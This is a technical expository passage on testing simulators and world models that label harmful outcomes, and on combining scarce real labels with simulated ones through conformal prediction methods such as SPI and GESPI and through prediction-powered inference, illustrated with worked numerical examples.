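A developer can find wrong labels by repeating imagined attempts in the real world, but only after the simulator has produced those labels. The developer can also test the simulator in advance. However, some of the standard tests don't use real outcomes, so a simulator can pass them however poorly it matches reality.

### Checking the inference software

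Most simulators have settings that engineers cannot measure directly and must estimate from data, such as the friction between a gripper and a glass. In Bayesian inference, engineers start with a prior, a probability distribution over plausible values of these settings, and update it with observations to get the posterior. The exact posterior is usually too hard to compute, so software approximates it, and the approximation can be wrong.

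Simulation-based calibration checking looks for errors in that software. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, analyse the method, which works as follows:

1. Draw a setting from the prior.
2. Run the simulator with this setting to produce data.
3. Give the data to the inference software and draw, say, 99 settings from the posterior it returns.
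4. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than the setting from step 1. This count, from 0 to 99, is the rank.
5. Repeat many times and check that all ranks occur about equally often.

Given the simulated data, the setting from step 1 is a random draw from the exact posterior. If the software is correct, all 100 settings come from the same distribution, so the original one is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 99. The conformal guarantee uses the same kind of ranking argument. When the software returns a posterior that is too narrow, the original setting often lies outside it and the ranks cluster near 0 and 99. When the posterior is too wide, they cluster in the middle.

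Software that ignores the data and returns the prior also produces uniform ranks, because all 100 settings are then draws from the prior. Modrák and colleagues show that the developer can catch this by ranking a quantity that depends on both the settings and the data, instead of ranking the settings themselves. One such quantity is the likelihood, which is the probability of the data under each setting.

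With that addition, the check can in principle find any error in the computation, but it still can't show whether the simulator is accurate, because none of the five steps uses a real observation. Suppose a robot weighs its load with an accurate sensor, but the simulator wrongly models the sensor as reading 2 kg too high. On simulated data, the software correctly subtracts 2 kg, and the ranks are uniform. On a real 10 kg load, the estimate settles at 8 kg, and more readings only narrow the uncertainty around that wrong value. This example is adapted from Ruhlmann, Arbel and colleagues (2026), *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification*. As in the two-worlds argument, the check would give the same result in every world with the same simulator.

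Developers can repair a posterior with the same simulations they use to check it, but the repair has the same limit. In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) use simulated data to measure how much too narrow the posteriors are, then widen them by one constant factor. In one experiment, they shrank a posterior's standard deviation to a third of its correct value, so that a 95% interval would contain the true setting only about 49% of the time. Widening it by the method's factor of 3.08 raised coverage to 95.1%. This helps anyone who has to use a fast approximation, but they assume that the model is correct. If a false assumption in the simulator shifted every estimate by two posterior standard deviations, the repaired 95% intervals would still contain the true setting in 95% of simulated cases, but in only about 48% of real ones.

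They also tried drawing the simulated settings from the posterior for the observed data, which concentrates effort on settings that fit those data. In a simple model with exact inference, where no correction was needed, this made the posterior too narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.61 instead of the correct 0.71.

### Comparing real and simulated observations

A posterior predictive check compares the simulator with real observations. The developer infers a posterior over the simulator's settings from a real recording, runs the simulator many times with settings drawn from that posterior, and checks whether the real recording is typical of the simulated ones. To compare them, the developer uses summary numbers, such as a robot arm's peak motor current. If the real peak is higher than in 999 of 1,000 simulations, something is wrong with the simulator or the inferred settings.

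*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) describes this as one of the few diagnostics that can reveal misspecification. The diagnostic does not show whether the simulator or the inference is at fault. Running simulation-based calibration checking first only partly narrows this down, because neural networks often fail on data unlike their training data. A network that infers settings accurately from simulated recordings may still go wrong on a real one.

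A simulator can pass the test and still be wrong. The one with the mistaken weight sensor passes easily because a simulated load of 8 kg gives readings of about 10 kg, as the real load does. This simulator is not misspecified in the sense used here, since one of its settings reproduces the data perfectly, but that setting is the wrong weight.

A simulator that is accurate everywhere except where harm occurs is a more worrying case for harm labels. Suppose a robot arm moves boxes and, in the simulator, drops 0.1% of them whatever they weigh. The real arm also drops 0.1% of boxes up to 20 kg, but it drops 40% of heavier ones, which make up one box in 500. The developer compares 300 real movements with simulated batches of 300, and the speeds, paths and motor currents all match. The number of drops probably looks normal too, because about 96% of simulated batches and about 90% of real ones contain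 at most one drop. More than half of the real batches contain no heavy box.

A guardrail calibrated on this simulator would give each movement of a heavy box a 0.1% chance of harm, even though heavy boxes account for about 44% of all real drops. The simulator is still excellent by the usual measures, because the total variation distance between simulated and real cases is about 0.0008, so a 95% coverage guarantee loses less than a tenth of a percentage point.

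The developer would need about 3,700 ordinary movements for a 95% chance of seeing the arm drop at least one heavy box. Six movements with heavy boxes would give the same chance, but only a developer who already suspected that weight matters would run them.

### Measuring the gap across scenarios

A developer who can observe real outcomes in many scenarios can measure how often the simulator is badly wrong, as well as how wrong it is on average. *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves* (Iyengar, Lin and Wang, 2025) presents a method for this that treats the simulator as a black box. The method needs a random sample of the scenarios in which people will use the simulator, several real outcomes for each scenario, and a fixed number of simulated outcomes for each.

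For a yes-or-no outcome such as harm, the method works like this:

1. For each scenario, compute a confidence interval that contains the true harm rate with probability γ.
2. Find the largest gap between the simulated harm rate and any value in that interval. This is a pessimistic estimate of the simulator's error.
3. Sort the pessimistic gaps of all scenarios to get a quantile curve, which shows for each share of scenarios the gap that they stay below.
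4. To bound the error in a share τ of new scenarios, read the curve at γτ + (1 − γ) instead of at τ.

The shift in step 4 is necessary because some of the intervals miss the true rate. If γ is 0.87, then among the 10% of scenarios where the simulator is most wrong, the pessimistic gap is at least as large as the true gap in only about 87%. This means only about 8.7% of all scenarios can be relied on to have pessimistic gaps that large, so to bound the error in 90% of scenarios, the developer reads the curve at 91.3% (100% − 8.7%). A higher γ reduces the shift but widens the intervals, which raises the whole curve.

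This reading is exact only with a very large number of scenarios. For a finite number m, the theorem further corrects the position on the curve and lowers the guaranteed share of scenarios by √(ln(6/δ)/(2m)) + 1/m, where δ is the accepted chance that the whole guarantee fails. With 235 scenarios and δ = 5%, the guaranteed share falls by about 10.5 percentage points. Even the largest gap on the curve then comes with a guarantee for only 89.5% of new scenarios. A hazard that affects one scenario in 500, like the heavy boxes, could lie entirely in the other 10.5%. Limiting the reduction to one percentage point would take about 24,000 scenarios.

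Iyengar and colleagues tested the method on language models that simulate survey respondents. The scenarios were 235 questions from the World Values Survey, with up to 500 human answers and 200 simulated answers to each. They converted the answers to numbers between −1 and 1 and measured the gap as the squared difference between the human and simulated averages. All four models did better than random answering on more than 80% of the questions, but they were far off on some of the others, which a single average would not have shown. GPT-4o had the lowest curve throughout. The plotted curves use the large-sample version of the guarantee, so they leave out the 10.5-point loss.

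The amount of real data per scenario also matters. With only 50 human answers to each question, the curve was far too pessimistic, but with 500 or more it came much closer to the error measured on all respondents. Harm rates are small, so they need even more precision, yet live deployments rarely allow even 500 repeats of a scenario. If 10 of 500 real runs end in harm, the observed rate is 2%, but the interval that Iyengar and colleagues give for categorical outcomes extends to about 3.8%, so even a perfect simulator would seem to be off by almost two points.

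The scenarios must also be independent draws from the population the guarantee is meant to cover. A log of completed actions does not meet this condition if a guardrail blocked the riskiest actions.

### Correcting the estimates with real pairs

Once a test has shown that a simulator is wrong, a small set of real data can correct some of what developers infer from it. Ruhlmann and colleagues use pairs that each consist of a known setting and a real observation made at that setting. Their method relies on flow matching, which trains a network to move samples gradually from one distribution to another:

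1. Train an estimator on 50,000 simulations to infer settings from observations.
2. Use the real pairs to train a map that turns a real observation into one the simulator might have produced at the same setting.
3. Apply the estimator to this converted observation.
4. Use the same real pairs to train another map that moves the estimated settings towards the true ones.

They tried this with 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 pairs on four tasks. Two tasks were synthetic, including a pendulum whose simulator leaves out friction. The other two used physical devices. One was to infer the angle of a hatch in a wind tunnel from air pressure. The other was to use camera images from a light tunnel to infer the colour of a lamp and the effect of two polarising filters.

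All methods improved with more pairs. The corrected estimates were generally closer to the truth than those of three other methods, and on the physical devices this advantage was clearest with few pairs. For the pendulum and the light tunnel, an estimator trained only on real pairs did poorly even with 1,000 of them. A simulator with incomplete physics was therefore still useful, as long as real data corrected its estimates.

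Ruhlmann and colleagues also ran the rank check from simulation-based calibration checking with the test pairs in place of simulated ones. In the wind tunnel, where those pairs come from a physical device, the same check becomes a test against reality, because a false simulator now produces uneven ranks. The posteriors became better calibrated as the number of pairs grew. (Their appendix swaps the meaning of the two uneven patterns. Ranks that pile up at both ends show that a posterior is too narrow.)

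The paper gives no bound on the error that remains after correction, so a developer cannot work out in advance whether 50 pairs are enough. The correction also changes only the inferred settings, not the simulator. Even with the right amplitude and frequency, the frictionless pendulum still swings forever. Similarly, if a simulator left out the mechanism that causes a harm, its labels would miss that harm even with corrected settings.

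### Accrediting a world model

Engineers in safety-critical industries accredit a simulator for a declared use, on the basis of evidence that it is accurate enough for that use. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* adapts this practice to world models that generate video and serve as test environments. It proposes an admissibility ladder with five levels, each of which requires the one below:

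- **L0, generation quality:** the video looks realistic and stays coherent. This supports no claim about the policy under test.
- **L1, action-robust:** different actions lead to correspondingly different videos.
- **L2, envelope-declared:** the developer states the conditions and the length of rollout for which the world model's reactions are valid, and the system detects and refuses inputs outside them.
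- **L3, failure-attributable:** when something goes wrong at or beyond those limits, the developer can tell whether the world model or the policy caused it.
- **L4, verdict-transfer-validated:** within the limits, measured results in the world model correlate with real results. Only now does a test result count as evidence of safety.

The paper reports tests of the lower levels on two driving models, Vista and Epona, using 400 clips and eight manoeuvres. Vista's video was closer to real footage on both measures of visual quality. But Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of clips, compared with 33% for Vista and 12.5% expected by chance. On average, Epona's car also stayed within 1.8 m of the commanded path for 3.2 seconds, twice as long as Vista's. A developer who chose by appearance would have picked the model that responds less accurately to the policy.

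One pair of models is too few to show how often this happens. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because Vista's clips came from an earlier benchmark while the researchers generated Epona's themselves. The comparison still shows that visual quality cannot replace a test of actions. Both models were poor at starting and stopping, a serious weakness in a simulator meant to label collisions, since avoiding a collision often means braking to a halt.

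L1 is easy to pass because a model only has to follow commands significantly more often than chance. Vista passes despite getting two thirds of the manoeuvres wrong. A model can also follow the command and still get the outcome wrong, as when the video models show a cup rising with a gripper that missed it. The experiment did not test L3, L4 or most of L2, which need real-world data or methods that do not yet exist.

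Even L4 is a weaker test than harm labels require, because correlation can be high even when the predicted harm rates are all too low. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* ties validation to the intended use. By that standard, evidence that a world model ranks policies correctly is not enough to validate its harm probabilities. A developer who wants to use those probabilities should compare harm rates directly, in conditions where harm is likely. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model for safety-critical use, and recommends that regulators keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist.

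| Test | Data needed | Error seen | Error missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration checking | Simulations only | Faulty computation of the posterior | Any difference between the simulator and reality |
| Posterior predictive check | Real observations | Simulated data that look unlike the real data, from a faulty simulator or faulty inference | Wrong settings that reproduce the data; errors in situations absent from the data |
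| Rank check on real pairs | Real observations with known settings | Estimates that are biased or too certain in reality | Estimates that ignore the data, if only settings are ranked; errors in rare situations |
| Quantile curve | A random sample of scenarios, with repeated real and simulated outcomes for each | How large the simulator's error is and how it varies between scenarios | Errors in rare scenarios and in kinds of scenario outside the sampled population |
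| Visual quality (L0) | Real and generated video | Unrealistic or incoherent video | Wrong responses to actions |
| Action-following (L1) | Commanded actions and the resulting video | Video that ignores the commands | Wrong consequences of a correctly followed command |
| Correlation with real results (L4) | The same policies tested in the world model and in reality | Wrong ranking of policies | Harm rates that are all too low or too high by the same factor |

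## Adding a small set of real labels to a simulated calibration set

Comparing a simulator with reality produces some real labels. Suppose a developer has 39 of them and 10,000 simulated ones, and wants prediction sets that contain the real outcome 90% of the time. The 39 real labels are enough to set a valid threshold, but the threshold's true coverage depends heavily on which 39 cases the developer collected. The 10,000 simulated labels would give a stable threshold, but the simulated distribution may differ from the real one.

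### Why pooling the labels fails

Pooling the 39 real scores with the 10,000 simulated ones barely changes the threshold. The usual conformal procedure takes the 9,036th smallest of the 10,039 scores, and more than 99% of those are simulated. In the earlier example, where the model's errors are typically twice as large in reality as in simulation, pooling raises real coverage only from 68.4% to 68.5%. Even with 10,000 real labels, pooling would give real coverage of about 83%, whereas the real labels alone would give 90%.

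Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, tested pooling on images of 30 kinds of objects, mostly animals. For each kind they had 15 real photographs and 1,000 pictures from the image generator FLUX, and they wanted 95% coverage. Pooling missed this target for 18 of the 30 kinds. Coverage for Siberian huskies was 62.1%, compared with 61.1% using the generated pictures alone. The generated huskies look realistic, so inspecting them would not have revealed the problem.

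### Clipping the simulated threshold

The method in the same paper, called GESPI, lets simulated labels move the threshold only within limits set by the real ones. It runs the conformal procedure three times:

1. on the real labels, at the chosen miscoverage level α
2. on the real labels again, at a more lenient level α + ε
3. on the pooled real and simulated labels, at level α

An outcome enters the final prediction set if it is in the first set and in at least one of the other two:

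C(x) = C₁(x) ∩ (C₂(x) ∪ C₃(x))

Each of these sets contains the outcomes that score at or below some threshold. A union therefore takes the higher of two thresholds and an intersection takes the lower. If the three thresholds are q₁, q₂ and q₃, the final one is

q = min(q₁, max(q₂, q₃))

Since the second run allows more misses, q₂ is never above q₁. The rule therefore uses the pooled threshold q₃ when it lies between q₂ and q₁, and otherwise uses whichever of the two is closer to q₃.

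With 39 real labels, α = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, q₁ is the 36th smallest real score (40 × 0.90 = 36) and q₂ is the 34th (40 × 0.85 = 34). The final threshold lies between these two scores whatever the simulator produces. By the usual ranking argument, coverage is therefore at least 34/40, or 85%, and if no scores are tied, at most 36/40, or 90%.

In the example with larger real errors, the pooled threshold is about 2.3, while the 34th real score averages about 3.9. GESPI nearly always raises the threshold to the 34th real score, so coverage rises from 68.5% to 85%.

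Letting the simulator have any influence lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 85%. Bashari and colleagues call this loss, ε, an "admission cost" and prove that a developer cannot avoid it. Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage for every possible set of simulated labels. The guarantee would still hold if the developer wrote one arbitrary set into the program and reused it forever. That program would learn only from real labels, so new simulations cannot improve on the best worst-case guarantee that real labels give.

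As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests setting ε to a fraction of α, such as 0.2α or 0.5α. With few real labels, 0.2α can be too small to have any effect. For example, with 39 real labels and α = 0.10, setting ε = 0.02 puts q₂ at the 36th smallest score as well, because 40 × 0.88 = 35.2 rounds up to 36. The two limits are then equal, so the simulated labels change nothing.

A one-sided version of GESPI leaves out the first run and uses max(q₂, q₃) as its threshold. Simulated labels can then enlarge the prediction sets without limit, but they cannot push the threshold below q₂. The paper proves that coverage is at least 1 − α − min(ε, d), where d measures how different the simulated and real scores are. With a good simulator, d is small and the guarantee is close to the original target of 1 − α, but a developer who does not know d can count only on 1 − α − ε.

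### What simulated labels add

The table shows how these methods would perform with 39 real labels and a very large simulated set, for α = 0.10 and ε = 0.05. The spread is the standard deviation of true coverage across calibration sets, in percentage points. The inaccurate simulator is the one from the example, whose errors are half as large as the real ones.

| Method | Perfect simulator: average coverage | Spread | Inaccurate simulator: average coverage | Spread |
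|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels only | 90.0% | 4.7 | 90.0% | 4.7 |
| Pooling | 90.0% | under 0.5 | 68.5% | about 0.5 |
| GESPI | 88.6% | 3.6 | 85.0% | 5.6 |
| One-sided GESPI | 90.4% | 1.1 | 85.0% | 5.6 |

Real labels alone already reach the target coverage on average, so the simulator can improve the average only slightly. Its main benefit is making coverage more stable. With a perfect simulator, the one-sided version reduces the spread from 4.7 points to 1.1, and its coverage almost never falls below 90%.

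The standard version does worse here, even with a perfect simulator. In about 44% of calibration sets, the 36th real score is below the correct threshold, and the rule uses it anyway. As a result, the prediction sets are never larger than those from real labels alone, and the paper's claim that GESPI never underperforms the base method refers to this limit on size. Someone who worries more about missed harm than about large sets should probably choose the one-sided version.

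With the inaccurate simulator, both versions give lower and less stable coverage than the real labels alone. The paper therefore suggests first testing whether real and simulated scores differ, and ignoring the simulated ones if they do. But with a few dozen real labels, this test will detect only large differences.

### The score transporter

GESPI extends an earlier method, synthetic-powered predictive inference (SPI), which Bashari and colleagues published in 2025. SPI uses the real labels to translate each new score onto the simulator's scale. With m real and N simulated scores, it works as follows:

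1. **Windows.** The new case and the calibration cases together have m + 1 real scores. For each rank r from 1 to m + 1, compute a range of positions in the sorted list of simulated scores. If real and simulated scores had the same distribution, the r-th smallest real score would fall in this window with probability at least 1 − β.
2. **Score transporter.** Score a candidate outcome for the new case and find its rank among the real scores. If the score lies inside the window for that rank, replace it with the nearest simulated score at or below it. If it lies above or below the window, replace it with the score at the window's upper or lower end.
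3. **Threshold.** Include the outcome if its replacement is at or below the K-th smallest simulated score, where K = ⌈(1−α)(N+1)⌉.

If the model's errors are much larger in reality than in the simulator, most real scores lie above their windows. The transporter moves these scores down to the top of their windows before comparing them with the simulated threshold, so the set can include outcomes that the simulator's threshold alone would have excluded.

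SPI has two coverage theorems. The worst-case theorem uses R⁻(r) and R⁺(r), the lowest and highest positions in window r:

(number of r with R⁺(r) ≤ K) / (m+1) ≤ coverage ≤ (number of r with R⁻(r) ≤ K) / (m+1)

The lower bound follows from the rank of the new case's true outcome, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to m + 1. If the top of the window for that rank is at or below position K, the replacement score is too, and the prediction set contains the true outcome. These two positions depend on m, N, α and β but not on the values of the simulated scores, so the bound holds even if the developer chose the simulated data after studying the real calibration set.

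With 39 real labels, 10,000 simulated ones, α = 0.10 and β = 0.4 (the value used in the paper's experiments), the coverage bounds are 34/40 and 38/40, or 85% and 95%. SPI therefore also amounts to clipping the threshold to the range between the 34th and 38th smallest real scores.

The other theorem depends on how similar the scores are:

1 − α − β − d ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + β + d + 1/(N+1)

Here d is the total variation distance between the distributions of the r-th smallest of m + 1 real scores and the r-th smallest of m + 1 simulated scores, averaged over all ranks r. At β = 0.4 the theorem's guarantee is weak, since even a perfect simulator gets a lower bound of only 50% coverage for a 90% target. The authors explain that the β term allows for an extreme case in which every real score misses its window, and that coverage is usually much closer to the target.

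A developer can choose the simulated data after seeing the real labels. For example, they can adjust a simulator's friction until its scores resemble the 39 real ones, then use the same 39 labels to limit the threshold. SPI requires the developer to fix the number of simulated cases in advance, while GESPI's limits hold however the developer combines the data. Both methods require the world model and nonconformity score to be fixed without using these real labels.

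The extra data can also be older real data. One SPI experiment on predicting medical spending used 15 recent records per age group as the real data and 1,000 records from an earlier survey in place of synthetic ones. Coverage was close to the 90% target. Outcomes of last year's software patches could be used in the same way.

### Fifteen photographs per class

The GESPI experiment on photographs shows how much of the improvement comes from the generated pictures. The results below are averages over 100 random choices of data, with 500 real photographs of each kind used for testing. Each cell gives coverage, then the average number of labels in the prediction set, out of 30.

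| Object | Real only, 95% target | Real only, 93% target | Pooled, 95% target | GESPI, α = 5%, ε = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 100%, 30 | 94.1%, 4.0 | 62.1%, 2.9 | 94.1%, 5.2 |
| Jay | 100%, 30 | 93.3%, 6.8 | 35.4%, 5.8 | 93.3%, 8.5 |
| Magpie | 100%, 30 | 93.5%, 3.0 | 94.1%, 2.5 | 95.8%, 4.0 |
| Bicycle | 100%, 30 | 94.2%, 3.2 | 98.9%, 3.1 | 99.0%, 4.2 |

GESPI's sets contain between four and nine labels, compared with all 30 possible labels when real labels are used alone at the 95% target, but the generated pictures are not the reason for the reduction. Fifteen real labels are too few for a 95% target, so every possible label enters the set. A 93% target can use the largest of the 15 scores as its threshold, which was enough to make the sets small. Adding generated pictures made them larger again.

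The pictures improved coverage for the kinds of objects that FLUX draws well. For magpies, average coverage rose from 93.5% to 95.8% and varied much less between draws. With real labels alone at the 93% target, some draws of 15 photographs gave magpie coverage as low as 60%, while GESPI stayed near 95%. For huskies and jays, the pictures enlarged the sets without affecting coverage, because a photograph's set also depends on the thresholds for the other 29 labels.

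The usefulness of the generated data also depends on the generator. Bashari and colleagues tested SPI with pictures from Stable Diffusion as well as FLUX. Calibration on generated pictures alone covered 95.2% of cigarette lighters with Stable Diffusion, but only 67.0% with FLUX. SPI's coverage at a 95% target was 96.8% with Stable Diffusion and 94.2% with FLUX, so poor pictures reduced its coverage only slightly.

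When there are enough real labels to meet the target, simulated ones can lower coverage. At a 90% target, prediction sets calibrated on 15 real photographs alone covered 94.0% of beavers and averaged 3.6 labels. SPI with Stable Diffusion pictures reduced the average to 2.3 labels, but coverage fell to 83.4%, so misses rose from 6% to about 17%. The smaller sets would not justify the extra misses if the missed outcome were harm.

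Suppose a guardrail's operator has records of 15 real patches that caused harm, along with many simulated ones, and wants the prediction set to include "harm" for at least 95% of harmful patches. With α = 5% and ε = 2%, GESPI blocks every patch that the model rates at least as risky as the lowest-rated real incident. If that incident had a predicted risk of 3%, the guardrail blocks every patch rated 3% or higher. Simulated incidents can lower this threshold, for example to 1%, but can never raise it above 3%. On average, the guardrail will catch at least 15/16 (93.75%) of harmful patches, however bad the simulator is.

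### Ten proteins and a model that labels its own errors

Bashari and colleagues also tried GESPI with labels from the model under test, AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, or residues. The task was to reject residues that AlphaFold2 had probably misplaced. They used conformal risk control, a variant of conformal prediction that limits an average loss instead of the share of misses. The loss for each protein was the share of its residues that the system accepted even though they were misplaced by more than 3 ångströms (0.3 nanometres).

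The real data were 10 proteins with structures measured in a laboratory. The synthetic data were up to 1,000 related proteins without measured structures, so the researchers used AlphaFold2's own estimates of its errors as labels. In GESPI, these labels can only move the rejection threshold between two limits that depend on the 10 measured proteins.

For the protein T1029, with α and ε both at 5%, the share of rejected residues fell from 100% with real labels alone to 85.6% with GESPI. About half of the 14.4% that GESPI accepted were wrong, or about 7% of the protein. The guarantee allows this because it limits the average loss over proteins to 10%, but a biologist who relied on the accepted parts of T1029 would be badly misled. The result was better for the protein T1078, where rejections fell from about 91% to 48% and none of the accepted residues was wrong by more than 3 ångströms.

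The real-only result was so cautious because of the formula for the threshold. It adds the losses on the 10 proteins to an upper limit on the loss for a new protein, which the researchers set at 0.5, and divides by 11. To keep this average at or below 5%, the 10 losses can add up to only 0.05, or 0.5% per protein. At 10%, they can add up to 0.6, or 6% per protein. As with the photographs, the smaller rejection rate comes from the more lenient target. In setting the limit at 0.5, the researchers also assumed, based on AlphaFold2's usual accuracy, that it predicts at least half of every protein well. The guarantee would not cover proteins for which this is false.

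### Keeping some real labels separate

A developer can also avoid ε by using simulated labels only before the final calibration step. Chen and Li (2026), in *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction*, divide the real labels into two parts. They combine the first part with many synthetic labels to learn a threshold that varies from case to case, so that patches to a database might get a higher threshold than changes to a web page. On the second part, they measure how far each true score lies above or below its learned threshold. They then add the usual conformal quantile of these differences to every threshold.

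Coverage is at least 1 − α however poor the synthetic labels are, because the correction depends on real labels that were not used to learn the thresholds. The correction also cancels any error that all the learned thresholds share. If a simulator made every threshold too high by 0.2, the correction would be lower by 0.2 and the prediction sets would not change. Only errors about which cases are harder than others would remain.

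In tests on eight regression datasets, Chen and Li found that synthetic labels made the prediction sets smaller and coverage more even between easy and hard cases. Their method assumes that the cases with synthetic labels come from the deployment population, so a developer would have to run real proposed patches through the simulator instead of inventing new ones. It also doesn't solve the shortage of real labels. If a developer splits 39 real labels into 20 for learning and 19 for correction, the 19 are just enough for a 95% target.

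### What still depends on the real labels

The real labels must still come from the deployment setting, so labels for patches that a guardrail allowed can't support a guarantee about patches it blocked. Bashari and colleagues list this need for representative real data as a limitation of SPI.

The guarantee is also an average over cases. Chen and Li point out that a method can cover difficult cases too rarely and compensate with needlessly large sets on easy ones. The 85% coverage could be 90% for ordinary patches and 40% for the one patch in ten that changes a database. Separate guarantees for the two groups would require enough real labels from each.

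Coverage also varies between calibration sets, as it does with real labels alone. If a bad simulator pushes the threshold down to the 34th real score, about 18% of calibration sets of 39 labels will give true coverage below 80%. Coverage varies less with 100 labels, but *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that it still varies so much that the standard bounds are a poor indication of the coverage one user will get. A developer who wants more certainty can use a higher real score as the lower limit. With the 38th of 39, true coverage is at least 85% for about 98.6% of calibration sets.

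Very low miscoverage levels still require many real labels. The highest limit that n real labels can set is their largest score, which gives a worst-case coverage guarantee of n/(n+1). A simulator may raise coverage beyond that, but only more real labels can guarantee it. The last column of the table applies when the guarantee covers only harmful cases and 2% of deployments cause harm.

| Real labels | Highest worst-case coverage without including every outcome | Average number of deployments needed to collect that many harmful cases |
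|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.75% | 750 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 1,950 |
| 99 | 99% | 4,950 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 49,950 |

Simulated labels therefore do not lower the minimum of 999 real cases for α = 0.001. With 39 real harmful cases and a million simulated ones, the guarantee that holds for any simulator is still 97.5%, which allows 25 misses in 1,000.

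## Estimating real harm rates with prediction-powered inference

An operator with a 5% limit needs to know how often patches that the world model rates at 2% really cause harm. A prediction set calibrated on mixed data can rule out harm for a single patch, but it does not give this rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the rate from many simulated outcomes, corrected with a few real ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who can get many machine predictions but few measurements, in fields from astronomy to ecology. For a simple average, PPI is the same as the difference estimator that survey statisticians already used.

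### The estimator

To estimate a harm rate, the developer takes these steps:

1. Draw a large number of cases at random from the deployment population, such as proposed patches.
2. Run every case in the simulator and record 1 for harm and 0 for no harm.
3. Pick n of the cases at random and carry them out in reality as well. These are the paired trials.
4. Average the simulated outcomes of the other N cases.
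5. Add the rectifier, which is the average difference between real and simulated outcomes on the paired trials.

With f for the simulated outcome of a case and Y for the real one, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

The first term has expected value E[f] and the second has expected value E[Y] − E[f], so their sum has expected value E[Y], the real harm rate. The estimator is therefore unbiased for any simulator, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. A bad simulator only makes the estimate less precise.

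PPI can tolerate bad simulators because it uses the simulated outcome only as a covariate, a quantity that may help predict the real outcome. The labels on real outcomes still have to be right. An AI judge can safely label the simulated outcomes, but if it also labels the real ones, PPI estimates how often the judge labels an outcome as harm, which may differ from how often harm occurs.

### An example with 200 paired trials

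Suppose a simulator shows harm in 2% of 10,000 cases. The developer also runs 200 paired trials, with these results:

| | Harm in the simulator | No harm in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in reality | 3 | 9 |
| No harm in reality | 1 | 187 |

Harm occurred in 12 real trials and 4 simulated ones, so the rectifier is (12 − 4)/200, or 4%. The PPI estimate is 2% + 4% = 6%.

The standard error is √(σ²_d/n + σ²_f/N), where σ²_d is the variance of the differences between real and simulated outcomes and σ²_f is the variance of the simulated outcomes. Ten of the 200 differences are +1 or −1 and the rest are 0, so σ²_d is 10/200 − 0.04² = 0.0484. With σ²_f = 0.0196, the standard error is 1.56 percentage points.

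| Data | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations alone | 2% | 0.14 | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| 200 real trials alone | 6% | 1.68 | 2.7% to 9.3% |
| Both, combined by PPI | 6% | 1.56 | 2.9% to 9.1% |

Simulation alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but around the wrong value. PPI gives a slightly narrower interval than the real trials alone, as if the developer had run 231 of them instead of 200. Both wider intervals are enough to reject the 2% prediction, but neither shows whether the rate is above the 5% limit.

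PPI and the real trials give the same estimate here because the simulator showed harm in 2% of the paired cases and 2% of the others. If it had shown harm in 3% of the paired cases, those cases would probably be riskier than average. PPI would then lower the estimate to 5%.

The estimator also works if the world model under test replaces the simulator. If the model gives every patch a 2% chance of harm and the developer uses that probability as f, the two f terms cancel exactly, leaving the 6% observed in the real trials with a standard error of 1.68 points. The model's error doesn't bias the estimate, but its predictions don't make the estimate more precise either. Using labels sampled from its probabilities instead would add noise and raise the standard error to 1.95 points. A model that gives risky patches higher probabilities than safe ones would improve the estimate, even if all its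 probabilities were too low.

### Choosing the real cases

The proof that PPI is unbiased relies on random selection. If an engineer applies only patches that look safe, the rectifier measures the simulator's error only on those patches, where the error may be close to zero.

Selection does not have to be uniform as long as the developer knows the probabilities. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for unequal selection by giving each difference a likelihood-ratio weight, as weighted conformal prediction does with scores. The correction is exact for any fixed predictor because the study design supplies the weights. When researchers have to estimate the weights, some bias generally remains, and it depends on the errors in both the weights and the predictions. Weighting cannot correct for the absence of actions that a guardrail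 always blocks, because those actions have no chance of a real trial.

### Tuning the simulator on the same pairs

The pairs used to correct the simulator must not also be used to train it. Suppose a developer adjusts the simulator until it reproduces all 200 real outcomes. Every difference is then zero, so the rectifier is zero and PPI returns the simulated rate with a very narrow interval. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe this failure for any predictor that fits its labels perfectly. It can also happen when the developer trains the world model under test on the paired cases and then uses it as the predictor.

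The simplest remedy is to tune on some pairs and compute the rectifier from the rest, but this leaves fewer pairs for the correction. Cross-fitting uses every pair for both purposes. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply it to PPI. With 200 pairs and ten groups, it works as follows:

1. Split the pairs at random into ten groups of 20.
2. Tune the simulator on nine groups and compute the differences between real and simulated outcomes on the tenth.
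3. Repeat until each group has been the one left out. This produces ten tuned simulators and 200 differences.
4. Run the large set of cases in all ten simulators, average the outcomes, and add the average of the 200 differences.

Each difference comes from a simulator that did not learn from that pair, so the estimate stays unbiased however the simulator is tuned. This requires ten rounds of tuning and ten times as many simulations. Zrnic and Candès used satellite images and a few hundred field labels to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared. Cross-fitting gave narrower and more stable intervals than setting some labels aside for training.

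Chernozhukov and colleagues tested cross-fitting on data from a trial that gave people monthly cash payments. They had a language model predict each participant's outcomes and used only 10% of the real outcomes as labels. Their best version reduced the variance by 15% to 46% across 14 outcomes, compared with using the labels alone. Its 95% intervals contained the result from the full data in 94.7% of resamples on average, so the correction worked despite the model's imperfect predictions.

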